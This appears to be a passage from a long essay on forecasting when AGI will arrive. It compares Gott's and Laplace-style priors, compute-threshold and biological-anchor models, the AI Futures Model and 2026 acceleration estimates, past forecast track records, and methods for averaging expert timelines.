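For the eight-year-old Wall, this gave between two years and eight months and 24 years. The Wall came down 20 years later.

The search for AGI has lasted 70 years, so Gott's rule gives a 50% chance that it will last between 23 and 210 more years, ending between about 2049 and 2236. The chances of an earlier end and a later end are 25% each. But the search could end because people give up, or because a war or a ban stops them. In those cases, the rule could correctly predict the end of the search without predicting when AGI arrives.

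Carlton Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico, objects to the use of A. Before someone knows a thing's age, they can reasonably think there is a 50% chance that it is in the middle half of its lifetime. Once they know the age, they have to compare it with how long such things usually last. In one of Caves's examples, Gott's rule gives a woman celebrating her 50th birthday a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150.

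Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, explains the mistake with an imaginary collection of things that all started at random times. Half of those in progress are in the first half of their lives, whatever their lifetimes are. But a forecast for a search that is 70 years old should use only searches that are exactly 70 years old. If every search takes 100 years, all of those have 30 years left. If searches vary in length, the share that will last another 70 years depends on the distribution of lengths, and observing at a random moment provides no information about that distribution.

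Caves had collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department, and six were over ten. In 1999 he offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. By Gott's rule each dog had a 50% chance of doing so, so Gott could have expected to win $3,000 overall. He declined, saying that his rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the whole list. By mid-2008 all six dogs had died. Caves agrees that the rule works for a random dog of unknown age, but Gott had been applying it to things whose ages he knew, including himself.

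Baseball is a closer comparison with AGI because it also involves a long series of failures. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs had not won the World Series since 1908, and Gott's rule gave them a 50% chance of failing for another 99 years. If all 30 clubs had an equal chance each year, that probability would have been 3.5%. Caves didn't think the chances were exactly equal, but he considered the assumption reasonable because players, owners and managers all change in much less than 99 years. He used it to show that knowing something about baseball leads to a very different answer.

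He does accept Gott's rule when nobody can identify any relevant time scale. The rule requires a prior density for the total duration T proportional to 1/T². The chance of lasting longer than T is then proportional to 1/T, so something of age A has a chance of A/(2A), or 50%, of reaching twice that age. Ord got almost the same curve by assuming a constant hazard and treating all rates as equally likely. Gott's rule therefore relies on a prior, and that prior can come from indifference over rates, which is as open to question as indifference over the edge lengths of cubes.

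AI research has some relevant time scales, such as how long other ambitious technologies took to develop and how quickly computing power is growing. Caves also thinks watching how something develops is usually more useful than refining the prior. For AI, that would mean giving more weight to what current models can do than to the age of the field.

### Most observers come late

Even someone who accepts Gott's reasoning could object to his assumption that we are observing at a random moment. People who wonder when AGI will arrive are not spread evenly over the years since 1956. A few dozen people worked on AI in the early years, and many thousands do now. If the number keeps growing until AGI arrives, most of the people who ever ask the question will ask it near the end of the wait.

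Suppose the number of people asking when AGI will arrive grows by 11% a year, as AI publications did in the data Davidson used, and so doubles about every 6.6 years. If this growth continues for a long time until AGI arrives, half of all the asking takes place in the last 6.6 years, so a randomly chosen asker has a median wait of about 6.6 years. The middle 50% of askers have between about 3 and 13 years left, compared with 23 to 210 years for a random moment.

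That would make AGI seem very close, but Caves's objection applies here too. The calculation assumes that the person asking does not know when they live or how many people have asked before them. Someone who knows both needs a prior for how many people will ask in total. The same reasoning would have given a median of 6.6 years in both 1976 and 1996, if interest had been growing at the same rate. If the growth continues until AGI arrives, most people who ever use this reasoning will be right, because most of them live near the end. But that does not help someone in a particular year tell whether they are in the majority. The argument does reveal another arbitrary choice in Gott's method, since it is equally natural to start from a random moment or a random observer.

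### The first trial

Davidson's rule avoids some of these problems because it doesn't start from complete ignorance. It still requires a date for the first trial, a probability that the trial succeeds, and a reason to treat later years as further trials of the same kind, and critics dispute all three.

The start date matters a great deal under Laplace's rule. Davidson calculated that the chance of AGI by 2036, judged from the end of 2020, would be 7% if researchers had started in 1800 and 43% if they had started in 2000. With his preferred first-trial probability of 1/300, the same two dates give only 3.0% and 4.8%.

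But a forecaster may have reason to change the start date and the first-trial probability together. Someone who thinks AGI was hopeless until computers became powerful enough might start counting in 2000 and also think success was fairly likely once serious attempts were possible. With a start in 2000 and a first-trial probability of 1/100, Davidson's probability of AGI by 2036 rises to 12%, or to 25% if he counts research instead of years and 28% if he counts computing power.

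It is also hard to identify the first trial for an invention that depends on earlier ones. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb even if thousands of them had tried for centuries. Humphry Davy made a metal strip glow with electricity in the early 1800s, and others built short-lived bulbs over the following decades. In 1880, Thomas Edison's team tested thousands of plant fibres for a filament. A constant chance of success per trial describes those tests reasonably well, but it does not fit the whole period since the Greeks. AI research in 1957 may have been closer to the Greeks' position than to Edison's, because no computer of the time could have run anything like a modern model.

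The yearly trials are not independent either. Researchers learn from failed attempts, so a failure can bring the field closer to AGI.

Davidson agrees that a constant chance is unrealistic. He replies that nobody has to believe in the trials, because the rule also describes a spread of probability over the total effort that AGI requires. With p = 1/300 and one virtual success, the chance that AGI takes more than n years is:

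299 / (299 + n)

A forecaster who finds this curve reasonable can use it whether or not research resembles a lottery.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the trials are fictional, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about progress. In every curve in Davidson's family, the hazard falls with each further unit of effort. He acknowledges that the framework cannot express a belief that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070 but not before or after. He argues that the choice of framework makes little difference, but calls this argument "not conclusive".

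### How far reference classes help

Davidson answers the charge of arbitrariness mainly by arguing that common sense and history limit the inputs. A forecaster might decide, for example, that an ambitious project like AGI should have a 10% chance of success in its first 20 years. She can then choose the first-trial probability to match that figure, whether each trial lasts a month or a year. This removes the dependence on trial length that Laplace's rule had.

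This approach still requires a choice between measuring progress in years, research or computing power. Davidson's central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4%, 8% and 15% respectively. Part of the rise to 15% comes from a later start date, to which he gave half the weight in the computing-power estimate, but the probability still depends on the measure chosen, as it does to a greater degree in the cube factory. He combined the three estimates using weights he chose by intuition.

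He also thinks it would be hard to justify a first-trial probability above 1/50 or below 1/3,000. Counting in years from 1956, those limits give a 7.8% and a 0.3% chance of AGI in the next ten years. The first is about 24 times the second, so the historical comparisons leave a lot of room for judgement. For a forecaster with no other evidence, they still rule out both Laplace's 12% and the view that AGI is practically impossible within the decade.

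The comparisons are too coarse to separate one AI milestone from another. Davidson notes that his methods might give the same answer if the definition of AGI were slightly easier or harder to meet. AI that can do only nearly all cognitive tasks could arrive much earlier than AI that can do virtually all of them, yet both fit the description "an ambitious technology that a serious field is trying to build".

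Davidson's sensitivity checks show which assumptions affect the result, and someone who disagrees with an input can change it and see the consequences. This is an advantage over a bare appeal to indifference. But the checks cannot show which inputs are right, and Davidson limits the inputs using what he knows about past technologies. Someone who uses that knowledge has little reason to leave out what they know about AI itself, such as how quickly its computing power is growing and what each increase has made possible.

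## The view that growing inputs raise the odds each year

Forecasters who expect AGI soon usually base their forecasts on the inputs to AI development rather than on how long researchers have been trying to build AGI. Each year companies train their largest models with much more computing power, and researchers find algorithms that use it more efficiently. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. On this view, AGI requires some unknown amount of effective compute. A year without AGI shows that this amount is larger than any tried so far, but the next year's models will be trained with more.

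### A threshold somewhere in the next ten orders of magnitude

Suppose a forecaster thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten orders of magnitude, so between today's effective compute and 10 billion times as much. She expects growth of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, or about fourfold. In the first year the industry covers 0.6 of the ten orders, so the hazard starts at 6% a year. After five years without AGI, the industry has tried the lowest three orders, and the threshold must lie in the other seven. The hazard is then 0.6/7, or about 8.6%. If the industry has covered x orders and is growing by g orders a year, the hazard is:

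h = g / (10 − x)

Years without AGI raise the hazard by shrinking the denominator, but the numerator, the yearly growth in inputs, matters just as much. If growth slows to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year after the fifth year, the hazard drops to 0.2/7, or about 2.9%, less than half its starting value. The table assumes growth of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year up to the date in each row.

| Years without AGI | Orders left | Hazard if growth stays at 0.6 | AGI in the next 5 years | Hazard if growth slows to 0.2 | AGI in the next 5 years |
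|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6% | 30% | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 7 | 8.6% | 43% | 2.9% | 14% |
| 10 | 4 | 15% | 75% | 5% | 25% |

A slowdown after five years raises the median wait, measured from the start, from 8.3 years to 15. Calendar time has no effect of its own in this model. If growth stopped, the hazard would be zero no matter how long people had been waiting.

The hazard rises because the forecaster is certain that ten orders are enough. If she instead gives a 20% chance that no amount of effective compute would produce AGI, the hazard starts at 4.8%, climbs to 24% as the industry nears the tenth order, and then falls to zero. Davidson counted each 1% increase in computing power as a trial and set no upper limit. Under his rule, each trial is slightly less likely to succeed than the one before. The chance per order of magnitude can therefore rise or fall under the same growth in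 computing power. Anyone who thinks it is rising needs a reason to believe that AGI isn't many more orders away.

### Anchors from biology

The human brain is one such reason, because it shows that some amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's operations per second to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and future DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg used the same approach and arrived at the late 2020s, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

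In her 2020 report on biological anchors for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train and run a machine like the brain. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes her method. She estimated how much computation a brain does and how much it would currently take to train a neural network that does as much, then lowered the training estimate to allow for better algorithms. She did this with several anchors, including one based on all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history, and took a weighted average. Given her forecasts of spending and chip prices, the median date was about 2050 for transformative AI, which she defined as AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution.

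Her assumptions have held up better than her predicted date. Scott Alexander's February 2026 review, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits her with foreseeing that progress would come from scaling up computing power, and with being nearly right about spending and prices. Her largest error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She and Davidson, who published an updated version of her model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. In Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025, it grew 10.7-fold a year, mainly because algorithms became about 200% more efficient each year instead of the expected 30%. Her model required growth of roughly twelve orders of magnitude, which would take about 22 years at the rate she expected and 12 at the rate Epoch AI found.

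Cotra based her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress on a single study of image recognition, the same one Davidson used to compare research with computing power. She warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. She also lowered the rate, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a transformative system that doesn't exist yet. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and the image-recognition test was an easy one. When John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's 2023 model, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

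The corrected model agrees with many current forecasts, but those forecasts rely on the same recent growth, so the agreement is only weak evidence that 2030 is right. The episode is better evidence about how wide such forecasts should be, because Cotra's distribution gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress.

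A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested a less innocent explanation, that social pressure may have largely settled the answer beforehand, so a better figure for algorithms would only have led Cotra to adjust other inputs. Alexander replied that no other suitable study existed at the time, which left Cotra little freedom. The reader answered that when Cotra later shortened her forecast, she listed about five changes, none of them simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress, so she had had other ways to get an earlier date. It's hard to see how anyone could settle this, and the same suspicion applies to every model with many inputs chosen by judgement.

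Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method. He argued that the brain's computing power does little to constrain the date of AGI, because a machine may use computation completely differently. He also expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander compares this with aeroplanes, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could in 1920. Yudkowsky thought the prospect of a new approach made an earlier date more likely, because if existing methods would produce AGI only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

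Alexander thinks no such break had happened by February 2026. The biggest change since 2020 came around 2024, when companies began letting models use more computing power while working on an answer, and he considers it too small to count. Yudkowsky still seems to have been right that 2050 was too late, but so far this is because existing methods improved faster than Cotra expected.

The AI Futures Project thinks brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record compared with other predictions of their time, but it no longer uses the brain to estimate how much effective compute AGI requires. Its modellers argue that benchmark performance is now better evidence. This is a good answer to the complaint about brains, since benchmarks measure AI systems directly. But the modellers still have to decide what level of performance is enough, and a new approach could break a benchmark trend as easily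 as any other trend.

### The AI Futures Model in August 2026

The AI Futures Model simulates a leading AI company in which human researchers, AI coders and computing power for experiments together produce better algorithms. These raise effective compute, which makes the AI coders more useful for improving the algorithms further. The modellers run the simulation many times, drawing the inputs from their own distributions. Some inputs come from data, and the modellers describe the rest as intuitive guesses.

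The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The next is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researchers at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the simulation, it usually takes some time after that to reach AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The modellers estimate how much effective compute the Automated Coder requires in three ways.

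The oldest method uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to complete various coding tasks, and a model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. The horizon has been doubling every few months, but nobody knows how long it must be for a model to be an Automated Coder. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to reach 100 years. If the horizon doubles every four months, going from one month to 100 years would take about ten doublings, or three and a half years.

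The shape of the trend matters even more. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the modellers expect each doubling to come faster than the last, though how much faster is very uncertain. Changing the single input that controls this could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which offers a rival model with 8 inputs instead of 33.

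Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to use coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track the uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at regular intervals. If the uplift is u today and U when the Automated Coder arrives, and the doubling time is d, then:

wait = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

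Kokotajlo's estimates were 2 for today's uplift, 20 for the Automated Coder and five months for the doubling time. The uplift minus 1 has to grow 19-fold, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. In the full model, AI speeds up research, and the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more of the coding.

The evidence for these inputs is poor. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The AI company Anthropic surveyed its own staff in April 2026 and got an average estimate of 4. The formula gives May 2029 if today's uplift is 1.2 and September 2027 if it is 4. Staff estimates had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The modellers lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's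 newest model was above the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but this matters less for the doubling time as long as they don't exaggerate more each year.

The third method uses revenue. The modellers fit a curve relating the leading company's revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the leading score rises by about 15 points a year. They then guess how much a company would earn when it first builds an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. The modellers allow for this only by assuming slower growth than the past trend.

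Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement should count as some evidence, but the same person guessed the inputs for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that its authors may have leaned subconsciously towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw the simple model's results before he set his inputs for uplift.

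| Forecaster | Median, December 2025 | Median, April 2026 | Median, August 2026 | 80% interval, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

With Lifland's inputs, the December 2025 version had put the median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, about five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. About two of those years came from giving AI a smaller role in speeding up research before coding is fully automated. The old model had ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug. Three other changes each added about a year: slower growth in computing power and staff, an allowance for the computing power that experiments use, and revised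 estimates of other inputs. The group wrote that improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence had.

The forecast dates then moved earlier again because of new evidence. By April, the time horizons of recent models had continued on a fast trend, and Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder needed from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. By August, all three forecasters were using the same model and much the same evidence, yet the upper ends of their intervals were up to forty years apart.

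### A faster loading rate in November

The August forecast was out of date within three months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Barring a deliberate slowdown, the forecasters all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and the chances they give for AI at the level of top experts before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

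In the threshold example, doubling the growth rate after five years would raise the hazard from 8.6% to 17%. If AI causes the growth, the hazard could keep climbing, because each improvement would make the next one come sooner.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress requires researchers' work to speed up by much more than a factor of two. Effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so if only algorithms speed up, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where researchers' work and experiments matter equally, their work has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, a factor of 4 to 9. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones,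 so Cotra's rough guess is 10. Staff at Anthropic had reported about 12 in informal polls. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that AI explains so much of the acceleration. METR did not rule out a large role for extra computing power for experiments, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power. He also finds the polls hard to believe. By his calculation, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such trade-offs, the median answer was to give up 40% of their colleagues, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. Even a large speed-up in AI research might not extend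 to other fields, where data can be much harder to collect.

Tadepalli's comparison is a good reason to distrust the polls, though it uses answers from a different company. Outsiders can't do much more to settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The November forecasts therefore depend heavily on how much someone trusts METR's judgement of material that few others have seen.

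### How earlier forecasts of AI progress did

No forecast of AGI's date has been resolved in a way that everyone accepts, but many forecasts of benchmarks and revenue have. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared predictions by several groups with about 18 months of actual progress. The predictions came from surveys, a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025, and his own March 2025 article on whether AGI would arrive by 2030.

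| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

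Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI researchers did better but also expected slower progress than occurred. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He made five formal forecasts. Three of the outcomes fell within his intervals, and progress was much faster than he predicted in the other two.

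Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic. He says that someone who read their six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have done well. Even so, that range allows for developments taking three times as long as predicted. If the same were true of longer forecasts, a leader's prediction of AGI in two years could mean a wait of up to six years.

These results should move people towards expecting faster progress, but by less than the number of misses suggests. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Anyone who expected a return to the slower trend would have been wrong about most benchmarks at once, so many of the misses repeat one mistake. He also scored his own forecasts and chose which ones to discuss. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment,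 which are closer than test scores to what many people care about.

Forecasters did better in other comparisons. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median was fairly close on most of the other benchmarks, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. An earlier Open Philanthropy analysis of a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power. This suggests that good forecasts of inputs would not have been enough, because the forecasters were also wrong about how much capability a given amount of computing power would produce.

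The scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, whereas most forecasts predicted slower progress. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. The figure depends on the averaging method, with averages over categories of prediction ranging from 58% to 66% and averages over individual predictions coming to 75% or 84%. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, though its revenue figure for September 2026 was too low.

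### Where the earthquake comparison fails

Effective compute builds up towards an unknown threshold, like strain in elastic rebound. Seismologists can calibrate their models on past earthquakes, but AI forecasters have no earlier arrival of AGI to use. They can test their estimate of how fast effective compute grows, and the August model failed such a test within three months. But someone could predict that growth perfectly for ten years and still have the threshold wrong by several orders of magnitude. Benchmarks and coding uplift narrow the range only if the modellers have chosen the right level on those measures for AGI.

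The loading rates also differ, because plates move at nearly the same speed whatever people do, while the growth of effective compute depends on investors, chipmakers and governments. Alexander guessed in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that a collapse in AI investment would delay progress by only a year or two, since a rich company such as Google could buy its rivals' data centres cheaply. A reader objected that nobody would then pay for new chip factories. The industry would add about the same number of chips each year instead of a rising number, so the growth rate in orders of magnitude would keep falling. In the threshold example, a lasting slowdown to a third of the old rate adds nearly seven years, so the forecast depends heavily on which of them is right.

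A forecast of AGI can also change how quickly companies build it, whereas an earthquake forecast has no effect on the fault. Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause and an international agreement alongside their November forecast. If governments and companies took that advice and AGI came decades later, the delay would not show the forecast had been wrong.

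## A very wide distribution or no number at all

Even forecasters who use the same model can disagree by decades about how late an AI milestone might arrive. Someone who can't tell which forecaster is right could spread her probability widely enough to cover all their forecasts, as Toby Ord recommends. Or she could decide that no number is good enough to act on. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue something similar about the chance that AI causes human extinction, and part of their argument applies to the date of AGI.

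### Ord's case for breadth

Ord argued in 2026 that most people should spread their probability for AGI's arrival over a broad range of dates, rather than adopt either side of the usual debate between short and long timelines.

One of his reasons is that very capable, well-informed people still disagree. To settle on a narrow range of years, a forecaster has to think that anyone whose forecast falls outside it is very unlikely to see the question more clearly than she does. If those people are her peers, about as well-informed and as good at weighing evidence, any given one of them will see it more clearly about half the time. Many of them also come from other fields and use evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is well placed to judge.

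Ord's other reason is that many experts' own forecasts are wide. His example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 had a median of 2030. It implied a 28% chance that AI as good as top human experts would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% spread over later terms. Ord also compares forecasts that Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, made in 2023 of when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but the curves had the same shape and overlapped a good deal. Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved later and Erdil's earlier. Ord thinks averaging the three is a reasonable approach.

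His own forecast is for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038 and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He gives it about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years.

The width of individual experts' forecasts is the less dependable of Ord's two reasons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder was only a little over three years wide. That is an easier milestone, and the forecast assumes that nobody slows development, so it doesn't contradict the wide curve Ord described. But experts could each become more confident and still disagree. Ord's case would then depend entirely on their disagreement, and on whether they are forecasting the same event.

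### What forecasters expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May. In this survey, AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

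| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, barring a deliberate slowdown | 35% to 65% before 2028, depending on the forecaster |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human | Median 2032 |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI, as he defines it | Median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
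| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050, with a 50% chance of 2039 to 2065 |

The LEAP experts' median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. These results are approximate because the published figures are medians of separate answers.

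The panelists were also forecasting each other's judgments. An expert who expects AI to meet the definition in 2035, but thinks most of the panel won't agree until 2040, should answer 2040. A footnote in the institute's post describes the milestone differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

An earlier LEAP question caused similar trouble. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that it asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of several scenarios as the best match for 2030. Someone who answers 30% for a scenario may expect 30% of the panel to choose it, which is different from giving it a 30% chance of happening. The reader objected that the institute's report had presented the answers as probabilities of the scenarios, and the institute agreed to correct it.

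Another question in the eighth wave was how much AI will matter by 2040, which avoids the need to define AGI. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it will be comparable to a technology of the century, such as electricity. They gave 24% to a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and 11% to something on the scale of the rise of humans. Superforecasters' averages were almost the same. Adding the experts' 24% and 11% gives a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, but they gave only about 20% to AGI by 2039. Part of the gap comes from comparing averages with medians. The answers are also consistent if AI can change the world that much without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI, or without most of the panel agreeing that it has.

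Lists of forecasts often leave such differences out. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* has a single "AGI timeline" column that includes Elon Musk's end of 2026, Google DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis's roughly 50% by 2030 and the Metaculus community's 50% by 2033. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), from the forecasting company FutureSearch, collects 15 forecasts that roughly fit one definition, AI that can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than humans. Its author concedes that the definition is a stretch for some of them.

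A forecaster who widens her range to cover all the dates in such a list is partly allowing for confusion about what the question means. Ord's argument from disagreement applies only to the differences that would remain if everyone forecast the same event.

### How much an average of experts adds

Some ways of averaging two forecasts don't produce a wide distribution. Suppose two forecasters have lognormal distributions for the wait until AGI, one with a median of 4 years and the other with a median of 40, and both with a spread parameter of 1. An outsider could average the probabilities they give to each waiting time, or she could average the waiting times at which they reach each probability, using a geometric average because both forecasters think in multiples.

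| Forecast | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by | AGI within 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 1.1 years | 4 years | 14 years | 24% |
| Second forecaster | 11 years | 40 years | 144 years | 0.1% |
| Average of their probabilities | 1.7 years | 12.6 years | 93 years | 12% |
| Average of their dates | 3.5 years | 12.6 years | 46 years | 3% |

Both averages have the same median, but one makes AGI within two years four times as likely as the other does. Averaging the probabilities makes sense if one forecaster has roughly the right picture and the outsider can't tell which. Averaging the dates makes sense if both have the same picture and make random errors that partly cancel. Forecasters often disagree about basic questions, such as whether current methods can reach AGI at all, so the first case seems closer to the truth, which supports Ord's preference for averaging whole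 distributions. The shared median is less useful, since one forecaster gives a seven in eight chance that AGI will arrive before it and the other gives the same chance that AGI will arrive after it.

Equal weights also assume that the forecasters are equally good. Most superforecasters, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines them, ranked among the most accurate 2% in a year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The others had excellent records on a site for geopolitical questions. But Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did. That is a reason to give them less weight on next year's benchmarks, but a weaker reason to do so on AGI, because nobody has a record of forecasting it.

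Even a well-weighted average keeps any error that everyone shares. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 15 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is 1.9. Adding more forecasters can never raise it above 2.

Nobody can measure this correlation for AGI, but forecasts tend to move together. FutureSearch found that at least five of its 15 forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, while only Todd moved his earlier. All those who updated between January and April 2026 moved theirs earlier. They had seen the same new models, so some common movement is reasonable. Over five years, the average forecast on Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5. The spread of opinion at one moment is therefore a poor guide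 to how far the whole group may move later.

The LEAP panel also made short-term forecasts that could all turn out too low. When the survey opened, METR's 80% time horizon for coding tasks was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Three days before the survey closed, METR added an Anthropic model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The three groups had agreed closely, but most of the growth they expected for the year happened in less than three weeks. Someone who averages experts' forecasts should therefore probably use a wider distribution than the average gives.

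### The case against using the numbers

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in AI as Normal Technology. They are concerned about governments using forecasts of human extinction from AI, because a government should be able to justify a policy to the people it burdens. They do not object to researchers or companies using these forecasts.

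Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, one of which is to use past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, but it would still be accurate enough for insurance. Extinction from AI has no similar past cases. They considered animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, and concluded that neither is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

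Another way is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth from the thousands of small impacts they have observed, and they can use physics to estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor know of nothing comparable for AI.

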